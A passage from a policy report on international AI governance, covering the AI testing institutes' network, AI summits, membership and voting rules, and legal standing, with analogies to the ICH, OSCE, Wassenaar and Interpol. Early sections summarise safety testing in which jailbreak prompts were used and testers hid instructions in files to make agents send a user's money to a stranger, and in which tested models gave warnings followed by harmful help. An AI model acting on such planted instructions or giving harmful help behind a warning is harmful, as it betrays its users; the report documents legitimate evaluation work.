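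*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual exercise. The institutes compiled about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its safety rules), and translated them into nine languages. Human reviewers found 85.1 percent of answers acceptable for one of the two models tested and 73.7 percent for the other. The report names both models but does not match them to the scores. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where only about half of the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one model. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages.

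The institutes also tried to save labour by having a third AI model judge the answers. In six of the ten languages, the judge disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5 percent of the time, and in Japanese 18.9 percent of the time. Usually the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. One user had a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asked whether it would do for a DNA test. The model gave practical tips and recommended a lawyer. The AI judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer did not. Canada's testers also found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was not a valid test under Canadian law, because the copyright there had expired in 2016.

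*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks for the exercise on agents, half on fraud and half on leaks of sensitive information. Some were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an agent with an innocent job opened a file in which the testers had hidden an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. All the tools were simulated, so no money moved. The institutes used two AI judges instead of one, a lesson from the multilingual exercise, but the judges did no better. They disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge, and in most risk categories the worst results were in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

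*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the source of the figures for the judges, also records what each member did in each exercise. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Canada and Kenya did translation, annotation and analysis, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but the reports don't mention either country running a model. The reports may have left this out, or the two countries may have preferred not to run models. Either way, the mandate has a gap, because members who agree to "conduct joint testing" have not agreed on who gets to run the tests.

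### From safety to measurement

The American role shrank quickly. Adan and colleagues describe the United States as co-leading the pilot, providing "input" on the cybersecurity analysis three months later, and being absent from the exercise on agents. A new administration took office during this period, and in June 2025 it turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was to help industry develop voluntary standards.

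In December 2025 CAISI hosted the network in San Diego, alongside a large machine learning conference. The network made two changes that no parliament had to approve. The members dropped "safety" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator, which the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

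Two months later the members published what they agreed on and what they didn't. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of consensus, which few evaluators would dispute. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, check the quality of their results, and estimate the uncertainty. They should also fit the test conditions to the test's purpose, report each evaluation separately, make the main findings readable for non-specialists, and consider other languages and cultures.

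The members left five questions open. The first is whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how what it measures could lead to real harm. The others are what to test first when money is short, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it. A government that wants to use test results to decide on a release needs answers to most of these, above all the first, because without a risk model nobody can tell from a high score what might go wrong.

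In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guidance. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for third-party evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model, and keep proper logs. Individual members also published papers on three of the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, and France's wrote about priorities when resources are limited. Canada's argued for openness about methods, except where details would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. UK AISI mentions no paper on risk models or report templates. The members plan to work on agents next.

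### Did the narrower mandate keep the United States in?

The timing suggests that it helped. The United States skipped the last joint test held while the network still had "safety" in its name, and hosted the meeting at which the name changed. But it had never left the network, so nobody knows whether it would have done so without the change. Alternatively, the United States may have cared less about the subject than about getting its own drafts adopted. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the February consensus reflects much of CAISI's work, including its draft practices for benchmark tests. The July guidance also builds on a NIST document.

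Both explanations are probably partly true, and a designer can use either. A government is more likely to stay in a body if it can defend the body's subject at home and helped write its texts. The other members benefited in return, because guidance issued without the country that hosts most leading developers would have had far fewer readers who mattered.

They also gave up some tasks. In San Francisco they had already dropped incident monitoring, and neither the February list nor UK AISI's summary of the July guidance mentions the plan to share results from domestic evaluations. Adan and colleagues looked until October 2026 and found no joint exercise published after July 2025. For over a year, the network, which is known for testing models together, has instead published advice on how to test them. The change of mandate may not be the cause, since the joint exercises took a lot of work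 and more may follow.

The network's narrow mandate does not show that measurement can bring rivals together. China has never belonged to the network, although it attended the Bletchley summit, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted when the network was starting. NIST explains CAISI's participation partly as a way to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That argument may persuade people in Washington, but a body that includes China could not work on those terms.

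No public evidence shows that the network's outputs have changed a release decision, and it would be surprising if they had. The three models it named were already public, with downloadable weights, when the institutes tested them. In the later exercises, the scores were anonymous. Seah and colleagues write that results were not the main point, and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, also puts better methods ahead of ranking models. Individual institutes test models before release outside the network, under arrangements with developers. In 2024, CSIS quoted the director of the US institute as saying that all the leading developers had agreed to work with it on such tests. If an institute improved a pre-release test because of what it learned in the network, and a developer then held back a model, the public might never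 hear of it. The available evidence shows that the network has produced outputs and changed how its members test, but it does not show an effect on developers.

### The AI summits change their subject with the host

Unlike the testing network, which narrowed its subject, the AI summits broadened theirs. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments discussed the safety of the most advanced models. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and India held the AI Impact Summit a year later. The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) describes this as a shift "from safety, to action, to impact". The series has no standing mandate, so each host can choose the subject.

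The wider agenda has brought in more countries. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, and 89 countries and the EU endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). Many of them care more about access to computing power and help for local developers than about the behaviour of models they don't build, and their complaint about the earlier agenda was fair. But a wide agenda doesn't guarantee signatures. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement.

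It also leaves little to check. *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits*, from the Centre for Communications Governance in Delhi, criticized the New Delhi Declaration for having no way to track voluntary commitments. The non-profit Partnership on AI has since offered to track them itself, in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*. The summit promise that was easiest for outsiders to check had a deadline. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, a civil society group found after the deadline that six had fully kept the promise, four had partly kept it and six had fallen short.

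*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a July briefing from the Oxford Martin School, attributes the summits' limited effect on policy to informal structures, agendas that depend on the host, and an improvised secretariat. It recommends two tracks of participation, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agenda-setting and extra technical meetings. In the original memo of the same title, from January 2025, the first track was for countries with significant AI capabilities and their major companies, who would make decisions about advanced AI. The second, led by the host, was for everyone else who wanted to discuss AI's public benefits and social effects.

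The two tracks are the most useful of these proposals because one part of each summit would always deal with frontier AI, while the host could shape the rest. Without that decision, a secretariat would mostly make it easier for governments to keep changing the subject. The extra technical meetings could easily duplicate the testing network's work, so somebody would have to write down what each is responsible for. For now, the host still sets the agenda. Switzerland, which holds the next summit in Geneva in 2027, has appointed the former CERN director Fabiola Gianotti to help shape the summit's scientific positioning and practical focus, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*.

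### How medicine regulators kept a narrow mandate for decades

The International Council for Harmonisation has had a narrow technical mandate since 1990, when the medicine regulators and drug industry associations of Europe, Japan and the United States founded it to reduce expensive duplicate testing. Each regulator wanted its own version of much the same tests, so companies repeated studies, and often used more animals, to prove the same thing three times.

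The council deals with the technical requirements for registering medicines for people. It does not discuss prices or patents, or approve drugs. Experts from regulators and industry draft a guideline together. The regulators put the draft out for public comment, and they alone adopt the final text. Each then brings it into its own system. They used this process, for example, to settle how long to test a drug's toxicity in animals other than rodents. Some had asked for twelve months and others for six, and in 1998 they agreed on nine as the general rule. In 2000 they agreed on a common format for the whole application file.

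National authorities give the guidelines their force, as they do with the Basel Committee's capital rules. A company can ignore a guideline, but it must then persuade a regulator that its own method is as good, which delays its product. Companies have a reason to help write the guidelines because avoiding repeated tests saves them money. Critics have long objected that this lets the industry help write its own rules, and that poorer countries had to follow standards they had no part in drafting. The membership has since widened. China's regulator joined in 2017, which offers some hope that a narrow technical body can later admit a rival.

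The comparison with AI breaks down over regulatory approval. A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States, Europe, Japan or China until an authority approves it, whereas developers can release an AI model in most places without approval. Of the institutes that the Centre for Future Generations examined in 2024, only the EU AI Office had regulatory powers. Most of the agencies that receive the testing network's guidelines therefore cannot require anyone to follow them. Developers also face fewer duplicate tests, so they have less to gain from a common one.

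The science of testing AI is also less settled. Toxicologists had decades of practice when they argued over whether tests should last six months or twelve, while the network's AI judges and human reviewers disagreed in up to 41 percent of cases about whether an agent had done something harmful. A drug stays the same once it is made, but developers keep changing a model and its tools. A dangerous model can also do damage inside the company before anyone is asked to approve its release. A council guideline often takes several years to complete, and by then the AI models that prompted it would be obsolete.

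A designer can still copy the sequence in which specialists agree on a method, governments adopt it, and national authorities attach consequences. For AI, the last step is largely missing, and better wording in an international mandate can't supply it.

### A clause that an outsider can check

Vague mandates often sound definite. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) credited ministers at the UN's Global Dialogue with "a clear mandate" to make global AI governance more coherent, more inclusive and more focused on action. Nobody would be able to tell a year later whether it had become more coherent. The task of the UN's scientific panel is easier to judge, because the panel is to contribute a report every year and anyone can see whether it has appeared. The United Nations (2026) scheduled the first, a preliminary report, for July.

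A typical clause for a frontier AI body might read:

> Members will cooperate, as appropriate, to promote the safe development of advanced AI, including by sharing information and best practices.

Two officials who exchange one email have complied with this. If they exchange none, they can explain that it wasn't appropriate. The test for a better clause is whether an outsider, with no access to the meetings, can tell after a year if the members have met it. This one would pass:

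> Within ten months, the members' testing institutes will publish one protocol for measuring how reliably AI models refuse to help with fraud and cybercrime, in English and Chinese. At least four institutes, including one from each frontier host, will run it on the same two publicly available models and publish all their scores side by side, though they may withhold individual prompts. Within twelve months, each member will state publicly whether it, or a developer in its territory, has changed a test, a safeguard or a release because of the results. The body will not rank developers, approve releases or set limits on training, and will leave formal standards to the International Organization for Standardization. The institutes may revise the protocol, but only the member governments may change this mandate. They will review it after eighteen months, and it will end after two years unless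 they renew it.

After a year, the outsider looks for one protocol, four sets of scores and a statement from each member. The institutes can promise to publish their scores but not that the scores will agree, so the clause doesn't require agreement. The subject is deliberately modest, since refusals on public models reveal little about what a rival's best unreleased model can do, and neither Washington nor Beijing gains from helping fraudsters.

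Members could meet this clause with a poor protocol that changes nothing. The public statements are meant to expose this, since repeated answers of "no change" would give ministers reason to question renewal. Some governments will also hesitate to sign because the precise wording would make failure visible. If one of the frontier hosts won't sign even this, the designer will find out before the body is set up.

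## Choosing members and a voting rule when values differ

The clause at the end of the last section requires both the United States and China as members, and they don't share political values. But "shared values" can mean political values such as democracy and the rule of law, beliefs about which dangers AI poses, or professional norms such as what officials accept as a sound test. Members can share one of these without sharing the others.

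### Which shared values matter

Political sympathies strongly influence whom governments admit. Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club?* argues that leaders have preferred to judge whom to trust by geopolitical alignment, and that vague entry criteria let them admit allies and keep rivals waiting. A government can be an ally without being a democracy, but in the G7 alignment and shared values have mostly coincided. *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) attributes China's absence from the G7 to its different conception of domestic politics and the rule of law. The G7 admitted Russia in 1997 and expelled it after it seized Crimea in 2014.

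Many other bodies do without shared political values. Of the informal organizations that Vabulas and Snidal connect with China's rise since 1990, 35 percent include the United States but not China, 29 percent include China but not the United States, and 35 percent include both. The leaders of the BRICS countries have met every year since 2009, although their political systems are very different and China and India still dispute their border. The G20 became a summit of heads of government in 2008 because Western governments could not manage the financial crisis without China and other emerging economies. These examples show that rivals will join the same body, though it may not achieve much. Some critics think the G20 has had little effect on policy.

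Shared beliefs about a danger seem to matter more. For seven years, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security between experts and former officials. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant, said it takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Both sides fear that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, help hackers attack critical infrastructure, or draw the two countries into a war neither wants.

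This is the participants' own account, and the dialogue requires little of the two governments, which can disown anything said there. The Biden administration held one official AI dialogue with China, which Edelman's colleague Ryan Hass called "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The participants in both dialogues had the same differences in political values, so those differences can't explain why only one dialogue lasted.

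The two governments don't need to agree about every danger. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2026 Brookings discussion in which the speakers were kept anonymous. Participants noted that Chinese AI law already covers misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, but they disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of AI with human-level general abilities. Governments that disagree about when to take catastrophic risk seriously can still agree to keep pathogen designs away from terrorists. In this sense, requiring "shared values" adds little to requiring common interests, which a designer has to check task by task anyway.

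Professional norms also help, because officials who share them can settle a dispute by running the test again. China's medicines regulator joined the International Council for Harmonisation, the drug-testing body described in the last section, although Beijing and Washington had not moved closer politically. Its experts had to accept the council's methods of judging evidence. The AI testing institutes likewise found it fairly easy to agree that evaluators should describe their methods so that others can repeat the work. But professional norms don't stop a government from instructing its expert to block a text.

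Political values probably matter most when members have secrets to share. Adan and colleagues suggested in their 2024 proposals for the testing network that methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. A body that compares scores on public models can work with much less trust.

### Start with the like-minded or include rivals at once

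One membership strategy is to start with the governments that want the most cooperation and admit others as they come to want it too. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) made the best-known case for this strategy in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, arguing that bodies that start small tend to achieve deeper cooperation than those that start with many members.

Their reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose eleven governments want a common minimum period of safety testing before a developer releases a model. The most cautious government wants 11 weeks, the next wants 10, and so on down to 1. If all eleven vote by simple majority, they settle on 6 weeks, because that is what the government in the middle wants. If the five most cautious form their own club, the middle preference is 9 weeks. (The 1998 model uses a two-thirds majority, which doesn't change the main point.)

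The club's rule is stricter, but it doesn't apply to developers in the other six countries. If both countries that host frontier developers are among those six, the nine weeks of testing will cover hardly any frontier models.

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) showed that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments depends on assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. In his own model, one state proposes a list of members and a separate commitment for each, and if any invited state refuses, bargaining continues with another proposal. A reluctant state can then join with a small commitment without weakening anyone else's, and leaving it out only loses what it would have contributed. The Montreal Protocol worked roughly like this, since it didn't require all members to reach the same level. It came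 into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together consumed 82 percent of the world's CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

For AI, the answer depends on the task. A test format has to be the same for everyone, so a reluctant member can weaken it. Duties can differ between members, so the frontier hosts could test their developers' models while others translate prompts or check the results. Gilligan's model also leaves out what a rival learns by taking part, which is usually the main objection to inviting one.

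Starting with like-minded members also works only if the outsiders still want to join later. Chinese drug companies had good reason to want their products accepted abroad, but China's regulator joined the harmonisation council only 27 years after it was founded. A large power that has to wait may build its own body instead. Vabulas and Snidal describe this as typical when power shifts between states. Established powers first use informal clubs to protect the existing order, rising powers respond with their own clubs, and later both sides join bodies that include all the states that matter.

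Vabulas and Snidal think informal bodies work well when power is shifting, because neither side knows how the shift will end. A treaty might fix voting shares that look absurd ten years later. Regular meetings also let leaders find out whether a rival wants modest changes or a different order altogether. Governments have similar reasons to wait on AI, since a developer that leads this year may not lead next year. But Vabulas and Snidal admit that such flexible bodies are worse at making promises credible.

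AI already has competing clubs in China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the US-led Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. They also report that several participants in the Brookings discussion feared the two clubs would deepen the division into two camps, and thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents. If a small club plans to invite China in ten years, China may by then have its own format, with dozens of countries using it.

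Including rivals from the start avoids this. It also limits the founding text to what both sides can accept and lets either side obstruct the body from its first meeting.

### Should the testing network admit China?

The governments that founded the testing network chose the like-minded strategy but never wrote it down. The network included Kenya but not China, and in 2024 Adan and colleagues noted that it had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible.

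How much this matters depends on how the harm arises. Tanner and colleagues reported the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. By that measure, the network's coverage is not far from the Montreal Protocol's 82 percent. Ozone damage grows with each ton emitted, so a treaty that covers most emissions prevents most of the damage. But a single dangerous AI model with downloadable weights could cause harm everywhere, whichever country released it.

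China's absence also makes it more likely that the same things will be tested in two different ways. In their 2024 proposals, Adan and colleagues suggested the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank that tests AI models, as a possible participant. In July 2026 the academy launched its own international initiative on model evaluation and invited organizations around the world to pool their testing resources. If developers face one set of tests in Shanghai and another in San Francisco, governments will find it harder to compare their models. Chinese institutes could also show the network how Chinese models behave in Chinese and which safeguards the models' developers already use.

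The case against admitting China is partly about secrets. Techniques that draw out everything a model can do help competitors as well as testers, and Adan and colleagues warned that companies may give an institute less access if they expect the results to be passed on. Admitting China might also lead the United States, which has most of the frontier developers, to leave the network, because American officials justify their participation partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence. And if members decided by consensus, China could hold up texts that the present ten can agree on.

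Admitting China fully to the present network would therefore do more harm than good if it drove the United States out. The objections to including China in a single project on public models are much weaker, because it could find out most of the same things by downloading the models.

Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed three tiers of membership to avoid an all-or-nothing choice.

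| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | States with an established AI safety institute or equivalent | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources | Take part in all activities and help run the network |
| Associate member | States whose work on AI safety is at an early stage | Join working groups, use some shared resources, follow decisions without a vote | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
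| Observer | Other states, international organizations, universities and companies | Join particular projects | Give expert advice |

China could be an associate even though its work on AI safety is well past an early stage, because the proposal also opens this tier to states that core members hesitate to work with for security or political reasons. The British government did something similar at Bletchley Park when it invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others. Alternatively, the network could admit individual Chinese scientists or institutions as observers.

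The tiers make China's participation easier for Washington to accept, but they may make the network less attractive to Beijing, because an associate follows methods that others vote on. A government that has founded its own AI organization has little reason to accept a junior place in another. Observers are easier to recruit, but an observer such as a professor from Tsinghua can't commit the Chinese government to anything or make a developer change a release.

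Another idea in the same proposal looks more promising. Adan and colleagues suggested working groups that last only as long as one project, with non-core members invited to some of them. China and the United States could work as equals on one test protocol without sharing anything else. If they fell out, the group would end on schedule and nobody would have to expel anyone.

### Three bodies with rivals inside

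When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia and Western governments belonged to several bodies without a founding treaty, including the OSCE, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Arctic Council. All three work by consensus, and all three survived, but each lost different parts of its work.

**The OSCE** grew out of Cold War talks between East and West. Its 57 states send observers to elections, run field missions and discuss European security. The Austrian foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said it is not a "club of like-minded people", as Vindobona's *OSCE Ministerial Council in Vienna* (2025) reported. Any member can block a decision. In January 1992 the members agreed on an exception called "consensus minus one", which allowed them to take political steps against a state without its consent if it had grossly violated its commitments. They used this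 rule to suspend Yugoslavia the same year. The rule is of little use against Russia, because Belarus could object on Russia's behalf.

Russia refused to extend the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine, so the mission closed in 2022. The members also failed to agree on an annual budget from 2021 until March 2026. Russia accused the organization of serving the West and objected above all to its election monitoring and human rights work, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Ends Five-Year Budget Deadlock Under Swiss Leadership* (2026). The United States was also an obstacle. In December 2025 it demanded a budget cut of at least €15 million and threatened to leave.

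Washington largely got its way. The 2026 budget was €123.1 million, 10.9 percent below the 2021 figure, according to Ukraine's delegation (LB.ua, *В ОБСЄ вперше за п’ять років погодили річний бюджет*, 2026). More than 100 of about 2,000 employees lost their jobs (Swissinfo, *La OSCE supera un bloqueo de cuatro años al aprobar un presupuesto*, 2026). The following November, the members agreed on a budget for 2027. Russia's envoy said his country joined the consensus because spending on the OSCE's humanitarian institutions would stay at the 2026 level (TASS, a Russian state news agency, *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget*, 2026). Disputes over money don't always divide members the same way a war does. During the negotiations, the envoy had said that Russia and the United States both opposed any increase, while European governments wanted one (Sputnik, also a Russian state outlet, *Russia,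 US Oppose Increasing OSCE’s Budget*, 2026).

The OSCE kept going because some of its work needed no new unanimous decision. Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026) explained that, without a budget, the OSCE received monthly allowances at the 2021 level, which bought less each year as prices rose. Individual governments funded its projects in Ukraine through voluntary contributions of about €10 million a year, which Russia could not veto. In March 2022, 45 states also used an older procedure that lets a group of members send experts to investigate abuses without consensus. Still, Deutschlandfunk's *OSZE-Konferenz in Lugano begonnen* (2026) described the OSCE's activities to promote peace, democracy and dialogue as frozen, and its main value as being one of the last places where Russia and the West meet.

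The choice of a chair has no such fallback. On 3 December 2026 the members had still not agreed on who would lead the OSCE from January. "Without a chair, the organization is paralyzed," said Ignazio Cassis, the Swiss foreign minister and OSCE chair at the time, in Report's *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says* (2026). The conflict between Russia and the West was only part of the obstacle. A veto meant to reassure the great powers can also be used by any member in a dispute with a neighbour. Russia's envoy said that Turkey was blocking Cyprus, one of the candidates, according to TASS's *OSCE Ministerial meeting to be held in Switzerland’s Lugano* (2026).

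**The Wassenaar Arrangement** coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. Its 42 members include Russia but not China. They agree on lists of controlled goods, and each member then puts the lists into its own law. Since 2022 most proposals for significant new controls have failed. The discussions are confidential, but Western officials blame Russia, which benefits when the lists are out of date because export controls now restrict technology it wants to buy.

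The old lists still work because they have become national law, which a vote in Vienna cannot repeal. For newer technology, such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and several EU countries bypassed the deadlock by adopting similar controls at home. In September 2024 the United States waived some of its licence requirements for exports to countries that had done so. The Loop's *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance* describes informal groups as a second-best solution when formal organizations are stuck. In this case the body that was stuck was itself informal, and governments worked around it in a similar way. The new controls had less reach because the arrangement's remaining members had not agreed to them.

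**The Arctic Council** is the only one of the three in which Russia's rivals stopped the work. Its eight members left military security out of its mandate when they founded it. In March 2022, while Russia held the chair, the other seven suspended their participation in all meetings. That June they resumed projects that didn't involve Russia. After Norway took the chair in May 2023, all eight agreed to let the working groups make decisions in writing. In February 2024 they agreed to let those groups meet online, with Russians taking part.

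The scientists returned before the ministers, partly because nobody can monitor Arctic pollution or wildlife properly without data from Russia, which has about half the Arctic coastline. Professional norms probably helped, since these researchers had worked together for decades. Governments also took less political risk by letting scientists meet by video than by having foreign ministers meet in public.

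Members of all three bodies had different political values long before 2022 but still agreed on budgets, lists and research projects, so the difference in values alone probably does not explain the breakdown. It came when some governments began to gain from blocking decisions or found it unbearable to attend. Work was most likely to continue if it relied on national law, voluntary money or existing research programmes, and most likely to stop if it needed new unanimous agreement.

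This is a serious problem for AI because its tests go out of date faster than a list of controlled machine tools, which is still fairly useful after five years. An AI test from 2021 is no longer useful, so a testing body needs its members to approve updates at least once a year.

### How many members have to say yes?

Suppose a body has 12 members, including both frontier hosts, and each member agrees to a typical proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that exactly k members refuse is

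C(12, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(12 − k)

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of 12. This gives 0.2824 for no refusals, 0.3766 for one, 0.2301 for two, 0.0852 for three and 0.0213 for four. The chance that a proposal passes then depends on how many refusals the rule allows.

| Rule | Calculation | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.9^12 | 28% |
| Consensus minus one | 0.2824 + 0.3766 | 66% |
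| Two-thirds (8 of 12) | 0.2824 + 0.3766 + 0.2301 + 0.0852 + 0.0213 | 99.6% |
| Two-thirds, plus the consent of both frontier hosts | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.998 | 81% |

In the last row, 0.9 × 0.9 is the chance that both frontier hosts agree, and 0.998 is the chance that at least six of the other ten do.

Even if each of 12 members has an independent 0.9 probability of agreeing to a proposal, consensus fails nearly three times out of four. That probability would have to rise to about 0.944 for half of all proposals to pass. Allowing one dissenter more than doubles the success rate, but only if the dissenter can be any member. The OSCE's version ignores only the state accused of a violation. The other 11 must still agree, so the chance of passing is 0.9^11, or 31 percent, which is hardly better than under full consensus.

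Members' votes depend on one another, because diplomats usually revise a text until the last objector gives in, often in return for something else. Russia, for example, gave in once the OSCE had capped spending that Russia disliked. The simple model treats votes as independent and therefore overestimates how often consensus fails. If each of the OSCE's 57 members agreed independently with probability 0.9, about one proposal in 400 would pass, yet the organization adopted two budgets in 2026. The model also doesn't show that a text revised to win consensus may have lost the part that made it useful.

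Members also vote with their allies, which makes majority rule less effective than it looks. Suppose the 12 members form two blocs of six, one around each frontier host. Each bloc votes together and supports a proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the other. Each member still votes yes 90 percent of the time, but a proposal now gets the eight votes needed for two-thirds only if both blocs support it. Its chance of passing is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, under both consensus and the two-thirds rule. The chance is even lower if one host opposes proposals because the other made them.

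In the table, a plain two-thirds rule appears to beat one with a veto for the frontier hosts by almost 19 percentage points. But the United States, China or both voted against every extra proposal that passes under the plain rule. Gilligan points out that an electoral district that loses a vote in a national parliament must still obey the law, whereas a state that loses a vote in an international organization can refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. A body without a treaty has even less power over a state that loses a vote. If ten governments outvote the United States on a testing period for American developers, the developers will probably release their models as planned, and the American delegation may not come to the next meeting. The OSCE agreed to budget cuts that the United States demanded, partly because the American threat to leave was believable.

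Outvoting a frontier host is sometimes useful. A majority can publish a report that the host wants withheld, elect a chair, or adopt a test format for its own use. If enough countries with large markets then ask for that test, the host's developers may take it even if their government objects.

A designer can therefore choose the voting rule according to who has to carry out the decision. Where only the frontier hosts can carry it out, as with a delayed release, the body needs their consent, and a formal veto adds little to the power they already have. The other ten members may resent a formal privilege for two countries, and some would prefer consensus because it gives everyone the same veto. But consensus would let a member with no frontier developers block a test protocol over an unrelated quarrel, as Turkey reportedly did with the OSCE chair. For publications, appointments and technical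 methods, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that a host's opposition doesn't make the result useless.

A body also needs a fallback for any essential decision in case the vote fails. The OSCE had one for its budget, which kept its staff paid for five years. If members couldn't agree on a new test protocol, they could keep using last year's, though it would quickly become less useful. They could also set the rotation of the chair in advance, so that the next country took over unless two-thirds of the members objected.

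## Obtaining legal standing, staff and money without a treaty

Legal standing is the last of the four conditions, and it has two parts that a body can obtain separately. Legal personality lets the body rent an office, pay engineers and keep test files in its own name, which a group of governments that merely meets regularly can't do. Privileges and immunities protect the body, its archives and its staff from national courts and tax authorities. A body that gains legal personality without immunities can be sued.

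### Which tasks need legal standing

Testing institutes can meet, agree on a protocol, run it in their own laboratories and publish the scores on their own websites without forming a shared legal entity. The network of AI testing institutes had no legal identity of its own when it carried out its three joint exercises. Problems start when members want to employ staff, hold money or keep secrets jointly.

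A body without legal personality can't employ anyone, so members lend it officials or one government hires staff for it under that government's own rules. Daugirdas and Linos (2023), in *Back to Basics*, cite a vacancy at the Global Counterterrorism Forum, an informal body, that was limited to candidates "eligible to live and work in the Netherlands". An AI body with that restriction would struggle to recruit Chinese or American engineers. Staff also need immunity for their official acts, so that no government, including their own, can prosecute them over an unwelcome report.

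A body needs only legal personality to rent premises and hold funds. One member government can do both for the others, but the money is then in its account, where a new minister can freeze it.

A confidentiality agreement with an AI developer needs a party that can legally sign it. In a network of ten institutes, the developer has to sign as many as ten agreements, or sign one with an institute that isn't allowed to share what it learns with the others. A body with legal personality can sign one agreement on behalf of all the institutes. But if the body is immune from lawsuits, the developer can't take it to court over a leak, so the agreement should require arbitration of disputes.

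Immunity matters most for protecting the body's files. Suppose victims of a fraud committed with an AI model sue its developer and subpoena the body's unpublished test results. If the law makes the body's archives inviolable, the body can refuse. Developers will share more with that protection, but the victims may lose their best evidence. Daugirdas and Linos mention a harsher case, in which Haitians who blamed UN peacekeepers for a cholera epidemic couldn't win damages in national courts because the UN is immune.

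A body without legal standing can still make agreements with other organizations, but they are weaker. The OSCE, whose members dispute its legal status, mostly signs memoranda of understanding with the states where it works. In 2015 one of these states ended its memorandum and gave the OSCE a month to close an operation that had been there for sixteen years. Governments also offered to lend military drones and crews to the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine, but their armed forces couldn't lend to an entity without international legal personality, because nobody could assure the crews of immunity. The mission had to hire a commercial contractor instead, at significant expense.

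### Recognition through practice: Interpol

Interpol obtained its legal standing over about sixty years. In 1923, police officers from several countries met in Vienna and founded its predecessor by resolution. They avoided a treaty because they wanted as few legal restraints as possible. Nazi authorities took over the organization during the Second World War. The members rebuilt it afterwards and adopted its present constitution in 1956.

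For years the UN classified Interpol as a non-governmental organization, because its members appeared to be police forces. The UN's Economic and Social Council reversed this in 1975, and UN lawyers supported the change in 1982. That year France, where Interpol has its headquarters, recognized it as intergovernmental and gave it immunities. The US president designated it an international organization in 1983.

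The designation had practical consequences. A US government legal opinion, *Designation of Interpol as a Public International Organization*, describes a 1981 ruling that a court in Washington had jurisdiction over Interpol under a law on outsiders who cause injury in the city and regularly do business there. A man named El Omari later sued Interpol and lost. According to Peters & Peters' *Case Summary*, the court held that Interpol was a public international organization because only official government actors could belong to it.

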